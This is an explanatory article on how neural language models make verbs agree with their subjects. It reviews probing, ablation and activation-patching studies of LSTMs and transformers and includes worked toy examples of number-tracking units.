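# How language models make verbs agree with their subjects: evidence from causal interventions

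## Agreement, two hypotheses about it, and what an intervention shows

Subject-verb agreement is the requirement that a verb match the head noun of its subject in number. The head noun is the one that the rest of the subject modifies. English shows agreement mainly in the present tense with third-person subjects, as in *the key is* and *the keys are*. In "The key to the cabinets is on the table", the head is *key*, so the verb is *is*, even though the plural *cabinets* comes right before it. Linguists call a noun like *cabinets* an attractor because it can lead to the wrong verb form.

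Language models, the networks behind today's chatbots, learn to predict the next word by training on large amounts of text. They mostly produce the right verb form, although nobody tells them what a subject is. Since 2018, researchers have altered the internal states of these models to find out how they do this. It is still unclear whether a model contains something that could be called a rule, or a set of cues that give the same answer as a rule nearly every time.

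### Why word order is not enough

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, turned agreement into a standard test for neural networks. They chose it because the verb's form depends on how the words group together, and word order is a poor guide to that. Any number of words can come between subject and verb, so a program that looks back over a fixed number of words will miss some subjects. The rule "agree with the most recent noun" works at any distance, but it wrongly gives *are* after "The key to the cabinets", where the subject is *key*.

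The rule "agree with the first noun" works for that sentence but fails for others. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, give the example "The bankers knew the officer smiles", where *smiles* agrees with *officer*, the second noun. Another of their examples, "The farmer that the parents love swims", has a relative clause (a clause that modifies a noun) in the middle. *Parents* is the subject of *love* and *farmer* is the subject of *swims*, so the first verb is plural and the next is singular. Linguists call this clause an object relative because the farmer is the object of *love*.

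| Beginning of the sentence | Correct verb | Latest noun gives | First noun gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key … | is | is | is |
| The key to the cabinet … | is | is | is |
| The key to the cabinets … | is | are | is |
| The bankers knew the officer … | smiles | smiles | smile |
| The farmer that the parents love … | swims | swim | swims |
| The bankers knew the farmer near the parents … | smiles | smile | smile |

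The last row joins two of Marvin and Linzen's patterns, and there both shortcuts fail at once.

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) say that any agreement mechanism must recognise and store the subject's number, carry it to the position where the verb is expected, and raise the probability of the matching verb form there. The hard part is identifying the subject. As Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues point out in *Under the Hood* (2018), a model also has to work out which nouns go with which verbs.

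### How to score a model

After each word, a language model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To test agreement, researchers give the model "The keys to the cabinet" and compare P(are) with P(is). The model passes if P(are) is higher, even if a third word, such as *were*, is more probable than either. The task comes from psycholinguistic studies, in which people also make more errors when the second noun differs in number from the subject, as Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues recount in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020).

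A good test set pairs *key* or *keys* with a following *cabinet* or *cabinets* in all four combinations. A sentence is congruent if the two nouns have the same number and incongruent if they don't. Incongruent sentences are harder, but Marvin and Linzen kept the congruent ones too, because errors on them can be revealing. For instance, a model might output a plural verb whenever it has read two nouns, which would be wrong when both are singular.

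Yao and colleagues score more strictly, giving a model credit only if it is right on both "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". A model that always outputs the singular verb therefore gets no credit, whereas ordinary scoring would give it half. They also measure what they call the agreement gap, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two verbs' probabilities. For example, if P(is) is 0.20 and P(are) is 0.02 (invented values), the ratio is 10 and the gap is about 2.3. The gap is useful because an intervention can halve it without changing which verb is more probable.

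Comparing sentences within a pair is useful because a sentence's probability reflects what it is about as well as whether it is grammatical. A correct sentence on an odd topic can easily be less probable than a faulty one on a common topic. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) derived this formally and tested it on 280,000 English and Chinese sentence pairs. When they ignored the pairing, probability separated grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones poorly. In *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021) also found that models do better on verbs to which they already give a high probability in that context, so a good score on *is* and *are* is weak evidence about rarer verbs.

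### Two kinds of network

The earlier experiments used LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps information in memory cells. At word *t* the content of a cell is

$$C_t = f_t\,C_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde{C}_t$$

where $\tilde{C}_t$ is a candidate value based on the current word and the network's previous state. The forget gate $f_t$ and the input gate $i_t$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at every word. A cell could store the subject's number in the way that Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues lay out in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019). Its input gate opens at *keys* and stays shut while *cabinet* goes by. Its forget gate meanwhile stays at 1, which despite the name means that the cell keeps everything. Just before the verb, an output gate releases the content.

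Current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer keeps a separate vector, a long list of numbers, for every word position and updates these vectors in a stack of layers. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes a weight for every position up to the current one and copies over a weighted mixture of what those positions hold. A feed-forward network, made up of neurons, then processes each position separately. Both the heads and the network add their results to the vector already at that position. A head can thus bring the grammatical number of *keys* to the position before the verb in a single step, however many words lie between, whereas an LSTM has to carry it through each of those words. This helps experimenters because they can roughly locate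 the information about number by layer and word position.

### Two hypotheses that mostly give the same verb

The rule hypothesis is that one mechanism finds the structural subject and passes its number to the verb in every construction. The cue hypothesis is that several partly independent signals jointly determine the verb's form. These signals could include the number of the latest noun, the number of the first noun, and a default form that takes over when the others are weak. It is unclear which form would be the default. Marvin and Linzen suggest the singular, because singular verb forms are more frequent. Lakretz and colleagues, in their 2019 paper, suggest the plural, because a form like *greet* is also the infinitive and goes with *I* and *you*.

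Ordinary text hardly distinguishes the two hypotheses. Linzen and colleagues collected about 1.35 million present-tense verbs from Wikipedia and trained a small LSTM on part of them to predict each verb's number from the words before it. It was wrong in 0.83% of the test cases. They then trained a version that received only the common nouns, in order, and it was wrong in 4.2% of cases (4.5% when it also received pronouns and names). A bare list of nouns is therefore enough for about 95% of verbs. But when the last noun before the verb was an attractor, meaning that it differed in number from the subject, the network with only common nouns got 46.4% wrong. Such sentences are a small part of the corpus, so a model can do very well on average without handling them.

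Incongruent sentences help, but they don't settle the question either. A vote that gives enough weight to the first noun produces the correct verb after "The key to the cabinets", and a rule mechanism that sometimes picks the wrong noun makes errors that look just like a vote's.

Philosophers considered this problem long before language models existed. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, takes up a distinction from the philosopher Martin Davies. A system conforms to a rule if its inputs and outputs match the rule, so a system that had memorised every sentence separately could conform. Davies's stronger condition also requires a "causal common factor", a single component used in every case. The two kinds of system may behave identically, but an intervention can distinguish them, because changing the common factor affects every case, while changing one memorised entry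 affects only that entry. The cue hypothesis falls somewhere between these extremes, with a few shared processes that each handle some of the cases.

### Probing, ablation and patching

Before interventions became common, researchers relied mainly on probes, which are classifiers trained to read some property, here the subject's number, from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, because the probe has no effect on the model's predictions, as Belinkov stresses in *Probing Classifiers* (2021). In one experiment Belinkov reviews, Ravichander and colleagues built training data in which a certain property was useless for the model's task, and a probe could still learn to read that property from the model.

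Ablation interferes with the model itself by setting a component's activity to zero, or to its average over many sentences. The experimenter then measures how P(is) and P(are) change. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. Both methods remove everything the component carried, so a fall in accuracy may mean that the component carries information about grammatical number, or that it carries something else the model needs at that point.

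Activation patching is narrower. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining such methods to non-experts, describes it as an experiment with two prompts and three runs. For agreement it goes like this:

1. Run the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and save its internal activity.
2. Run it on "The key to the cabinet" and note the gap between *is* and *are*.
3. Run "The key to the cabinet" again, but overwrite one component's activity at one word position with the saved activity, and note the gap again.

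If the output moves towards *are*, the patched activity carried some information about the number of one noun, which is the only difference between the sentences. Patching this pair won't reveal where the model represents the language or the topic, because those are the same in both sentences. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the choice of pair determines what a patch can find. If the pair differs in "cabinet" versus "cabinets" instead, the same procedure traces the attractor.

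An experimenter can patch a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer, or a subspace (a set of directions in activation space, each a weighted combination of neurons). *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys these options and reserves the word "mechanism" for a causal chain from input to output, which requires much more than one component whose patch has an effect.

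Yao and colleagues express the results of both methods as percentages. Necessity measures how far ablation shrinks the gap towards zero, and sufficiency measures how far a patch moves it towards the gap of the other sentence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the gap is +3 for the singular sentence and −3 for the plural one. A patch that brings the singular sentence's gap to 0 has moved it half the distance to −3, so its sufficiency is 50%. An ablation with the same effect has a necessity of 100%. High values are not proof, though, because a patch can also produce the expected verb through a pathway that ordinary sentences never activate, as Liu and Chen show in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026).

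### A toy example

The two models described here are imaginary, and all their numbers are invented. A singular noun has the value +1 and a plural noun −1. Each model computes a gap, which favours the singular verb when it is positive. The structure-guided model finds the subject and multiplies its value by 0.8. The voting model adds 1.4 times the first noun's value to 0.6 times the latest noun's value, without singling out a subject.

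On "The key to the cabinets", the structure-guided model computes 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, and the voting model computes 1.4 − 0.6 = 0.8. Both output *is* and make it a little more than twice as probable as *are*. Their verbs also match on the other three combinations of singular and plural. The next step is to patch both models.

| "The key to the cabinets" | Structure-guided model | Voting model |
|---|---|---|
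| No patch | +0.8 (*is*) | +0.8 (*is*) |
| Subject's number patched to plural | −0.8 (*are*) | −2.0 (*are*) |
| Attractor's number patched to singular | +0.8 (*is*) | +2.0 (*is*) |

Patching the subject is the natural experiment to try first, and here it flips the verb in both models, so a flip is no evidence for either hypothesis. The patch to the attractor tells them apart. It does nothing to the structure-guided model, while in the voting model *is* becomes about seven times as probable as *are*. Someone who recorded only the winning verb would miss this. (Typing *cabinet* in place of *cabinets* would give the same hint. What the patch adds is the location of the influence.)

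By itself, an effect of the attractor counts only against a rule that finds the subject precisely. Suppose a third model looks for the subject but finds it imprecisely. It gives the subject a weight of 0.7 and the attractor a weight of 0.3, adds the weighted values and doubles the result. This gives 0.8 without a patch, −2.0 with the subject patched and +2.0 with the attractor patched, the same results as the vote.

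To separate the blurred rule from the vote, we have to change the structure but keep the nouns. Linzen and colleagues did this with sentence beginnings like "The toy of the boys" and "The toy that the boys". Both have the same nouns in the same order, but the next verb agrees with *toy* after *of* and with *boys* after *that*. After *that*, the blurred rule swaps the two weights, so the gap becomes 2 × (0.3 − 0.7) = −0.8 and the verb is plural. The vote stays at +0.8, which wrongly makes the verb singular.

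### Four tests

A single patch, then, is not going to decide between the hypotheses. Four tests together come closer.

If a model uses one rule for every construction, the same components should produce agreement whether the verb directly follows its subject or a phrase or clause separates them. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, identified the most influential neurons for each of several constructions and counted how many the constructions share. Yao and colleagues located components with sentences like "The key to the cabinet" and tested them on relative clauses and on text from Wikipedia. In both designs, sharing is a matter of degree, and it is hard to say how much would amount to one mechanism.

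The *of* and *that* sentences can also test whether clause structure determines which noun the verb agrees with. The intervention overwrites whatever the model has stored about the clause and leaves the nouns unchanged. If the verb then agrees with the other noun, the model was using structure. The verb should not change if the model relies on the nouns' positions instead.

A rule should also work for any noun and any verb. Giulianelli and colleagues used a test set by Gulordava and colleagues with 41 real sentences and nine nonsense variants of each, in which random words of the same grammatical type replace the content words. A model that outputs the right verb form in the nonsense sentences is not relying on which nouns and verbs often occur together, such as *dogs* and *bark*. Likewise, a neuron that researchers find using *key* and *cabinet* should play the same role in agreement for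 nouns they did not use in the search.

The remaining test is whether independent routes also supply the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that two components can act like an OR gate. If either one is enough, breaking one of them changes nothing, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that it plays no part. Real models have backup heads that become active only when the usual head fails, and in one study that they cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect. Testing each route with the other one disabled avoids this mistake. Finding two routes supports the cue hypothesis only if they follow different nouns, since otherwise both may be copies of the same rule. The LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues examined in 2019 had something like this. A few units kept track of the subject's number across other nouns, while others encoded the number of the last noun, whether or not it was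 the subject.

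## 2016 to 2019: recurrent networks pass the test, and the first interventions

Before anyone intervened in a network to study agreement, researchers disagreed about whether a network could learn it from text alone. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg concluded in 2016 that text alone was not enough. Two years later, larger and better-tuned LSTMs got most of the sentences from the 2016 study right, and researchers began to ask how they did it.

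### Training on agreement and training on text

The LSTM that Linzen and colleagues trained on agreement had only 50 hidden units, and its low overall error rate of 0.83% comes mostly from easy sentences. To test the effect of multiple attractors, they selected sentences in which every noun between subject and verb is an attractor, like "The roses in the vase by the door are red". The network got 4.1% wrong with one attractor and 17.6% with four. A version that received only nouns got up to 84% wrong with four, much worse than chance, so the full network must have relied heavily on the other words.

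One of those words was *that*. In sentences with a single attractor, the error rate was 3.2% without a relative clause and 9.9% with a relative clause that began with *that* or a similar word. The rate was 25% when the clause omitted this word, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are". Some errors look like confusion between nouns and verbs. After "The ship that the player drives", the network predicted a plural verb even though the sentence has no plural noun, possibly because *drives* can also be a plural noun.

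The network may also have learned something closer to a rule. It predicted the right verb number after all 40 beginnings with *of* ("The toy of the boys") and after 37 of 40 with *that* ("The toy that the boys"). One unit followed the number of the first noun through the *of* phrase, but at *that* it reset and then took on the number of the second noun. The reset did not last through longer clauses. After "The houses that the man from the office across the street", the network wrongly predicted a plural verb. Linzen and colleagues observed these units without switching any off, so it's unclear how much this one contributed to the network's predictions.

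That network was trained only on agreement. When Linzen and colleagues trained an LSTM of the same size to predict the next word, it got 6.78% of all verbs wrong, eight times as many as the first network. With four attractors it did worse than chance, which suggests that the attractors were misleading it. A much larger Google language model, with about a billion parameters, got 28.5% wrong with one attractor. *Using Deep Neural Networks to Learn Syntactic Agreement* (Bernardy and Lappin, 2017) puts its error rate with four at about 45%. Linzen and colleagues concluded that training a network to predict words does not teach it agreement well enough, and that it needs direct training on the task.

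Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues overturned this conclusion in *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better* (2018). They trained language models on the same Wikipedia sentences and got far lower error rates.

| Language model | 1 attractor | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linzen and colleagues, 50 units | 32.6% | about 50% | about 65% | about 70% |
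| Kuncoro and colleagues, 50 units | 8.0% | 15.7% | 26.1% | 34.65% |
| Kuncoro and colleagues, 350 units | 3.0% | 5.7% | 9.7% | 13.8% |

Kuncoro and colleagues emphasise the size of the network, which clearly matters when there are several attractors. But with one attractor, their 50-unit network made about a quarter as many errors as the 2016 network of the same size, so much of the difference must come from how they trained it.

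### Nonsense sentences

A model could still achieve low error rates by relying on familiar pairs like *dogs* and *bark*, so *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018) tested LSTM language models in four languages on both ordinary and nonsense sentences. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". In Italian, the model's accuracy fell from 92.1% on the original sentences to 85.5% on the nonsense ones. Italian speakers' accuracy on the same task fell by about as much, from 94.5% to 88.4%.

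In English the LSTMs' average accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 81.0% to 74.1%, but accuracy rose on one of the two constructions tested and fell on the other. It rose from 67.5% to 82.5% on sentences with two joined verbs, like *presents* and *states* in the example, because some of the original sentences were ambiguous and the replacement words were less so. It fell from 89.6% to 68.7% on sentences with a clause between the subject and its verb, which is the case that matters here. These figures are rough because the test has only 41 original English sentences, but the English models seem to have relied on familiar word combinations more than one would infer from the average.

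Gulordava and colleagues "tentatively conclude" that recurrent language models can build abstract grammatical representations. One of their English LSTMs, with two layers of 650 units, became the network whose internals other researchers studied.

### The first noun

Nonsense words don't remove cues that come from word order. In talk slides for their paper, Kuncoro and colleagues point out that the subject is the first noun in around 80% of the Wikipedia sentences with several attractors. A network that memorised the first noun would therefore do well on the sentences that were supposed to be hard. The researchers built a control test in which the first noun was no longer a reliable guide, and concluded that first nouns had confounded the LSTM's good results.

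They also trained recurrent neural network grammars, which assemble words into phrases and represent each finished phrase as a single item. With four attractors, these grammars got 9.4% wrong, compared with 13.8% for the best LSTM. Giving an ordinary LSTM the same phrase boundaries as extra symbols did not improve its results. So a network that has to build phrases handles the hard sentences better, and the plain LSTM probably wasn't fully building phrases.

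Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé (2021), in *Are Transformers a Modern Version of ELIZA?*, later pursued this suspicion with a different kind of agreement. In French, the participle in "Les offres que les directeurs ont acceptées" (the offers that the directors have accepted) agrees with the object, *offres*. They tried four shortcuts, which copy the number of the first noun, the last noun, the last word marked for number, or the majority of such words. The last-noun shortcut was right 88.6% of the time, and their LSTMs 80.8%. In the 3,149 sentences where every shortcut fails, the LSTMs were right only 34.9% of the time, compared with 74.1% for transformers. This is what one would expect if LSTMs rely heavily on such cues, though it doesn't prove that they do so for English subjects and verbs.

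### Reading the number word by word

Giulianelli and colleagues wanted to know where in a sentence agreement errors arise. They trained probes on Gulordava's English LSTM to predict whether the main verb would be singular or plural. Each probe read one kind of activation in one of the two layers: the hidden state, the memory cells, or one of the three gates. Averaged over the words of a sentence, the probe on the upper layer's memory cells was right 91% of the time when the LSTM preferred the correct verb and 65% of the time when it preferred the wrong one.

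Next they trained a separate probe for each word position, using sentences that all had the subject at position 0, an attractor at position 3 and the verb at position 6. "The keys in the cabinet over there are" would fit, counting from *keys*. They tested each probe at every position. If the network stored number in one fixed format, a probe trained at *keys* should also work at *cabinet*.

Probes trained at the subject did poorly at later words, but probes trained at steps 1 to 5 worked fairly well on one another's steps. The LSTM apparently encodes number one way when it reads the subject and another, more stable way as it carries the information towards the verb. A probe can therefore fail at a word even though the LSTM still encodes number there in a different format.

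In the sentences that the LSTM got wrong, the probes were already less accurate at steps 0 and 1, before any attractor. At steps 4 and 5, after the attractor, their accuracy fell below chance. Giulianelli and colleagues take this to mean that the information was gone, but a probe with no information should be right about half the time, so a lower score may mean that the state now encoded the attractor's number.

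Either way, many errors seem to begin with a poor encoding of the subject. This matters for the two hypotheses because even a correct rule will fail if it receives the wrong number for the subject. Linzen and colleagues had noticed such errors in their own network, for instance with "Japanese aircraft make", where the subject is easy to find but its form doesn't show whether it is plural.

### Nudging the hidden state

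If the subject's number is badly encoded, correcting the encoding at that point should make the correct verb form more likely. Giulianelli and colleagues ran the LSTM up to and including the subject, then applied their probes to its hidden state and memory cells. They computed how far each probe's prediction was from the correct answer, changed the activations slightly in the direction that reduced this error, and let the network read the rest of the sentence as usual.

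For a standard logistic probe, the change is easy to write down. The probe multiplies the activations $h$ by a set of weights $w$ and turns the result into a probability $p$ that the verb is plural. Let $y$ be 1 if the correct verb is plural and 0 if it is singular. One step down the gradient of the probe's error then gives

$$h' = h + \eta\,(y - p)\,w$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, which they set to 0.5. Suppose the correct verb is plural. If the probe already gives plural a probability of 0.9, the activations move by only 0.05 times $w$. If it gives 0.2, they move by 0.4 times $w$. The intervention thus leaves well-encoded subjects almost alone.

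Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on Gulordava's original sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonsense versions. The starting figures are a little below Gulordava's own, and Giulianelli and colleagues could not explain why. The gain on the original sentences is only three more correct verbs, from 32 to 35 out of 41, although they call the effect very large. The gain on the nonsense versions is more convincing, with about 18 more correct out of 369.

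The nudge also had lasting effects inside the network. The probes remained more accurate at later words, including the probes that read the gates, which the nudge had not edited. After "An official estimate issued in 2003", the LSTM had originally given *suggest* a slightly higher probability than *suggests*. With the nudge, *suggests* was clearly more probable, mainly because the probability of *suggest* had fallen.

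The experiment showed that the LSTM uses information the probes had found, which the probes' accuracy alone could not have shown. It gives less evidence about how the LSTM uses that information, because the experimenters supplied the correct number at the subject. As with the toy models in the previous section, strengthening the subject's number helps both a network that follows a rule and one that takes a vote.

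### Splitting a prediction into words

Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, started at the verb and calculated how much each earlier word had contributed to its score. They used the same English LSTM. Its score for a verb is a weighted sum of the hidden state plus a constant. If one can split the hidden state into a part $\beta$ that comes from a chosen word and a part $\gamma$ that comes from everything else, the score splits too:

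$$z = D\beta + D\gamma + b$$

Here $D$ holds the output weights and $b$ is the constant. $D\beta$ is then the chosen word's contribution.

Keeping $\beta$ and $\gamma$ apart is the hard part, because the LSTM repeatedly squeezes sums through curved functions such as tanh. Suppose two inputs of 1 go into tanh, which gives tanh(2) = 0.96. Whichever input we add first accounts for 0.76 and the other for only 0.20. Jumelet and colleagues average over all possible orders, so each input gets 0.48. (These averages are Shapley values, which come from game theory.)

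The gates multiply information from different words, so the method also needs a rule for which word to credit with the result. When a later word opens a gate and lets the subject's information through, the method attributes the result to the subject, because the later word may determine when the subject's number passes through but not whether it is singular or plural.

The method can also isolate the intercepts, constants that the network learned in training and adds at every step. Jumelet and colleagues applied the method to sentences like "The boys near the car greet" and checked which verb form would score higher if they counted only some of the contributions.

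| Subject and attractor | Full network correct | Subject's contribution only | Gate intercepts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both singular | 99.2% | 93.0% | 99.8% |
| Singular subject, plural attractor | 87.2% | 90.3% | 98.8% |
| Plural subject, singular attractor | 92.0% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Both plural | 99.0% | 100% | 7.0% |

The singular verb nearly always scores higher when only the intercepts are counted, while the plural verb always does when only a plural subject's contribution is counted. Jumelet and colleagues call this default reasoning, meaning that the network predicts a singular verb unless it gets enough evidence for a plural one. That evidence comes mainly from a plural subject.

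Marvin and Linzen had suggested a singular default, which they explained by singular verbs being more frequent. That explanation doesn't work here, because the plural forms of the test verbs were over five times as frequent as the singular ones in this network's training text.

It is less certain how much singular verbs depend on the default. Jumelet and colleagues also removed every interaction with the intercepts and kept only the subject's direct contribution. In an earlier version of their calculation, which did not average over all orders, the model then chose the right verb for singular subjects only about 15% of the time. In the corrected version, the figure is 72.7% with a singular attractor and 60.5% with a plural one. They say their conclusions stand, and the intercepts very clearly favor the singular in both versions. But the corrected figures imply that a singular subject provides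 some evidence of its own.

### Subject or first noun?

A default could be one of the cues in the cue hypothesis, since it favours the same verb form whatever the structure of the sentence, but it could also be part of a rule. "Use the plural if the subject is plural, and otherwise the singular" is a correct rule of agreement, and a network that follows it has to carry a signal only for plural subjects. A plural attractor that overrides the default would be evidence against the rule, and the drop to 87.2% suggests that this sometimes happens. But a rule that occasionally picks the wrong noun could also cause the drop.

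A bigger gap in the evidence is that the subject is the first noun in every sentence used for the table, so a network that carried the first noun's number to the verb would show the same strong contribution from the subject. The nudging experiment has a similar weakness, because it never changed a sentence's structure while keeping its nouns the same. Linzen and colleagues had made that comparison with *of* and *that*, but in a network trained specifically on agreement, and without intervening.

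Researchers also did not yet know which parts of the network produced agreement. The nudge changed hundreds of activations at once, and the calculated contributions covered the whole hidden state, so neither showed whether the network used the same few units for every sentence or different units for different constructions. In 2019, Lakretz and colleagues looked for individual units that carry grammatical number.

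## 2019 to 2021: number units and a syntax unit in LSTMs

In 2019 Lakretz and colleagues switched off each of the 1,300 units in Gulordava and colleagues' English LSTM, one at a time. They found that when another noun comes between the subject and the verb, agreement depends heavily on two of those units. They also found units that track the number of the most recent noun, whatever its role in the sentence, and a unit whose activity tracks the structure of the clause. The network seems to combine a method guided by sentence structure with a cruder one based on the most recent noun, although the evidence for the structural guidance is less direct than later descriptions of the work imply.

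### Switching off one unit at a time

Lakretz and colleagues generated their test sentences from templates so they could vary one thing at a time. The simplest template gives sentences like "The boy greets the guy". Others put something between the subject and the verb: one or two adverbs, a pair of adverbs joined by "and" ("openly and deliberately"), or a phrase such as "near Pat" or "near the car". The researchers used 20 nouns for subjects and objects and 15 verbs, and generated 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural. They left out relative clauses, which contain a second verb that must agree with its subject.

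They set the activation of one unit at a time to zero and measured accuracy again. Two units in the second layer, 776 and 988, had unusually large effects on accuracy.

| Sentence type | Full network | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy openly and deliberately greets | 98.7% | little change | 82.0% |
| The boys openly and deliberately greet | 99.3% | 79.2% | little change |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | little change | 54.2% |
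| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | little change |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 78.3% | little change |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2% | little change | 54.0% |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2% | 63.7% | little change |

("Little change" means a drop of less than 10%.) Removing unit 776 substantially lowered accuracy only when the subject was plural, from 92.0% to 48.0% when a singular attractor came between the subject and the verb. Removing unit 988 did so only when the subject was singular, from 87.2% to 54.2% with a plural attractor. Lakretz and colleagues therefore call 776 the plural unit and 988 the singular unit, and call both long-range number units. On the Wikipedia sentences of Linzen and colleagues, removing 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, while removing 988 made little difference.

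After "The boys near the car", the correct verb is always plural, so an accuracy of 48% means that the damaged network still gave the plural verb the higher probability in about half of the sentences. Calling this guessing would be misleading. If the network had relied only on the latest noun, accuracy would have been close to zero, so something besides unit 776 must still favour the plural in many sentences. It could be a leftover trace of the subject's number, or just the frequency of particular verb forms.

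The sentences with joined adverbs show that the two units also help when there is no second noun. When both nouns are plural, removing 776 still lowers accuracy by about 20 points, even though agreeing with the latest noun would also give a plural verb. When both are singular, removing 988 has little effect. This fits the singular default that Jumelet and colleagues found in the same network.

### How one cell carries a number past another noun

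To see how a single unit could do this, Lakretz and colleagues recorded its gates and its memory cell word by word. The cell follows the update rule from the first section, and an output gate $o_t$ determines how much of the content the rest of the network receives:

$$C_t = f_t\,C_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde{C}_t \qquad\qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(C_t)$$

The sentence "The boy near the cars greets" illustrates the behavior of the singular unit, 988. The values below are invented but follow the pattern the researchers recorded. The unit stores a singular subject as a negative number.

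| Word read | Candidate $\tilde{C}_t$ | Input gate $i_t$ | Forget gate $f_t$ | Cell $C_t$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy | −1.0 | 1 | 0 | −1.0 |
| near | −0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | −1.1 |
| the | +0.1 | 0 | 1 | −1.1 |
| cars | +0.9 | 0 | 1 | −1.1 |

At *boy* the forget gate closes, which clears the cell, and the input gate opens, so the cell takes the candidate value of −1.0. From then on the forget gate stays open and the cell keeps its content. The input gate does not close completely at *near*. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this delay is useful for compound nouns. After "the school", the next word may be *buses*, and then the cell has to take its number from *buses*. An attractor can't follow the subject that closely, so the delay does no harm.

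The input gate is shut at *cars*. The candidate value is +0.9 because the noun is plural, but the rule multiplies it by zero, so the cell stays at −1.1. The network must predict the verb next, so the output gate opens and the unit's activation becomes tanh(−1.1), or about −0.8. The unit has negative weights to singular verbs and positive weights to plural verbs. If these weights are −1 and +1, the unit adds 0.8 to the score of *greets* and subtracts 0.8 from the score of *greet*. Ablating the unit removes this difference of 1.6, which by itself would make *greets* about five times as probable as *greet*.

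The plural unit is nearly inactive during the same sentence because its input gate opens only for plural subjects, so removing it does no damage when the subject is singular. The two units are also connected to each other's gates, and while one is storing a number, these connections push the other's gates towards closing. Only the connections from 776 to 988 were unusually strong, so the inhibition may work mostly in one direction.

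### Units that follow the latest noun

Removing unit 776 or 988 barely affected agreement in sentences like "The boy greets", so the network must also store the subject's number elsewhere. Lakretz and colleagues looked for it with a probe that read all the units except these two. They trained the probe at the subject and tested it at each later word of incongruent sentences. A score of 1 means the probe separates singular from plural perfectly, 0.5 means it does no better than chance, and 0 means it consistently gets them backwards.

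The probe did fairly well up to the article before the second noun. At the second noun its score fell to about 0, which means the other units had switched to the number of *cars*. A probe that read only unit 776 or only unit 988 stayed accurate throughout. The same switch probably explains why the probes of Giulianelli and colleagues fell below chance after an attractor.

Lakretz and colleagues then identified ten short-range units in the second layer. Each clearly encoded a noun's number while the network was reading that noun, and each had separate output weights for singular and plural verbs. But the encoding flipped when the network read a noun of the opposite number. To test the units' importance, the researchers switched off all ten together, and in another run all ten plus units 776 and 988. Both ablations lowered accuracy on the easy sentences (those with nothing or only adverbs between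 subject and verb) more than switching off random groups of the same size did (p < 0.01). They report the significance of the drop but not its size, so it is hard to say how much agreement depends on these ten units.

When the network got a verb wrong, units 776 and 988 almost always still held the right number. Lakretz and colleagues describe this as a qualitative impression and suggest that the short-range units may have interfered. In the worked example, unit 988 contributes 1.6 in favour of *greets*. If the units that follow *cars* contribute 2.0 in favour of *greet*, the network outputs *greet*, although the stored number is correct. The larger contribution would then decide the verb, as the cue hypothesis proposes.

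The accuracy figures are compatible with such a vote. Accuracy for plural subjects with a singular attractor rises from 92.0% to 99.2% when *kindly* separates the attractor from the verb, perhaps because the short-range signal fades. The vote is harder to reconcile with Giulianelli and colleagues' finding that many errors begin with a poor encoding of the subject. But they used sentences from Wikipedia, in which the subject can be a word like *aircraft*, which has the same form in the singular and plural. The template sentences have subjects like *boy* and *boys*, whose number is easy to encode.

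### A unit that follows the clause

The walk-through does not explain why the input gate of unit 988 opens at *boy* and stays shut at *cars*. Both are nouns, so the gate needs some signal that the subject has already appeared and that its verb is still to come. Lakretz and colleagues searched for units that could supply this signal.

They used syntactic depth, the number of phrases still unfinished at a given word, as a proxy for structure. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the depth is 1 at *Ten*, rises to 6 at *teachers* and falls to 2 at *are*. Depth tends to increase with a word's position in the sentence, so they sampled words to remove this correlation. A regression on the activity of all units predicted depth well, with an R² of 0.85. A small group of units, which they called syntax units, had much larger weights in the regression than the rest.

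The activity of one of these, unit 1150, rose at the subject, stayed up until the main verb and dropped right after it. This pattern held with two adverbs before the verb, with a phrase like "near the car", and with an intervening relative clause that had its own verb, as in "The boy that watches the dogs greets". A unit that only stayed active until the next verb would have dropped at *watches*, so this last case is the best evidence that 1150 follows the structure of the sentence.

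The unit also has the right connections. A gate's value is a squashed sum of everything that feeds into it:

$$i_t = \sigma\left(w\,h^{1150}_{t-1} + \text{other inputs}\right)$$

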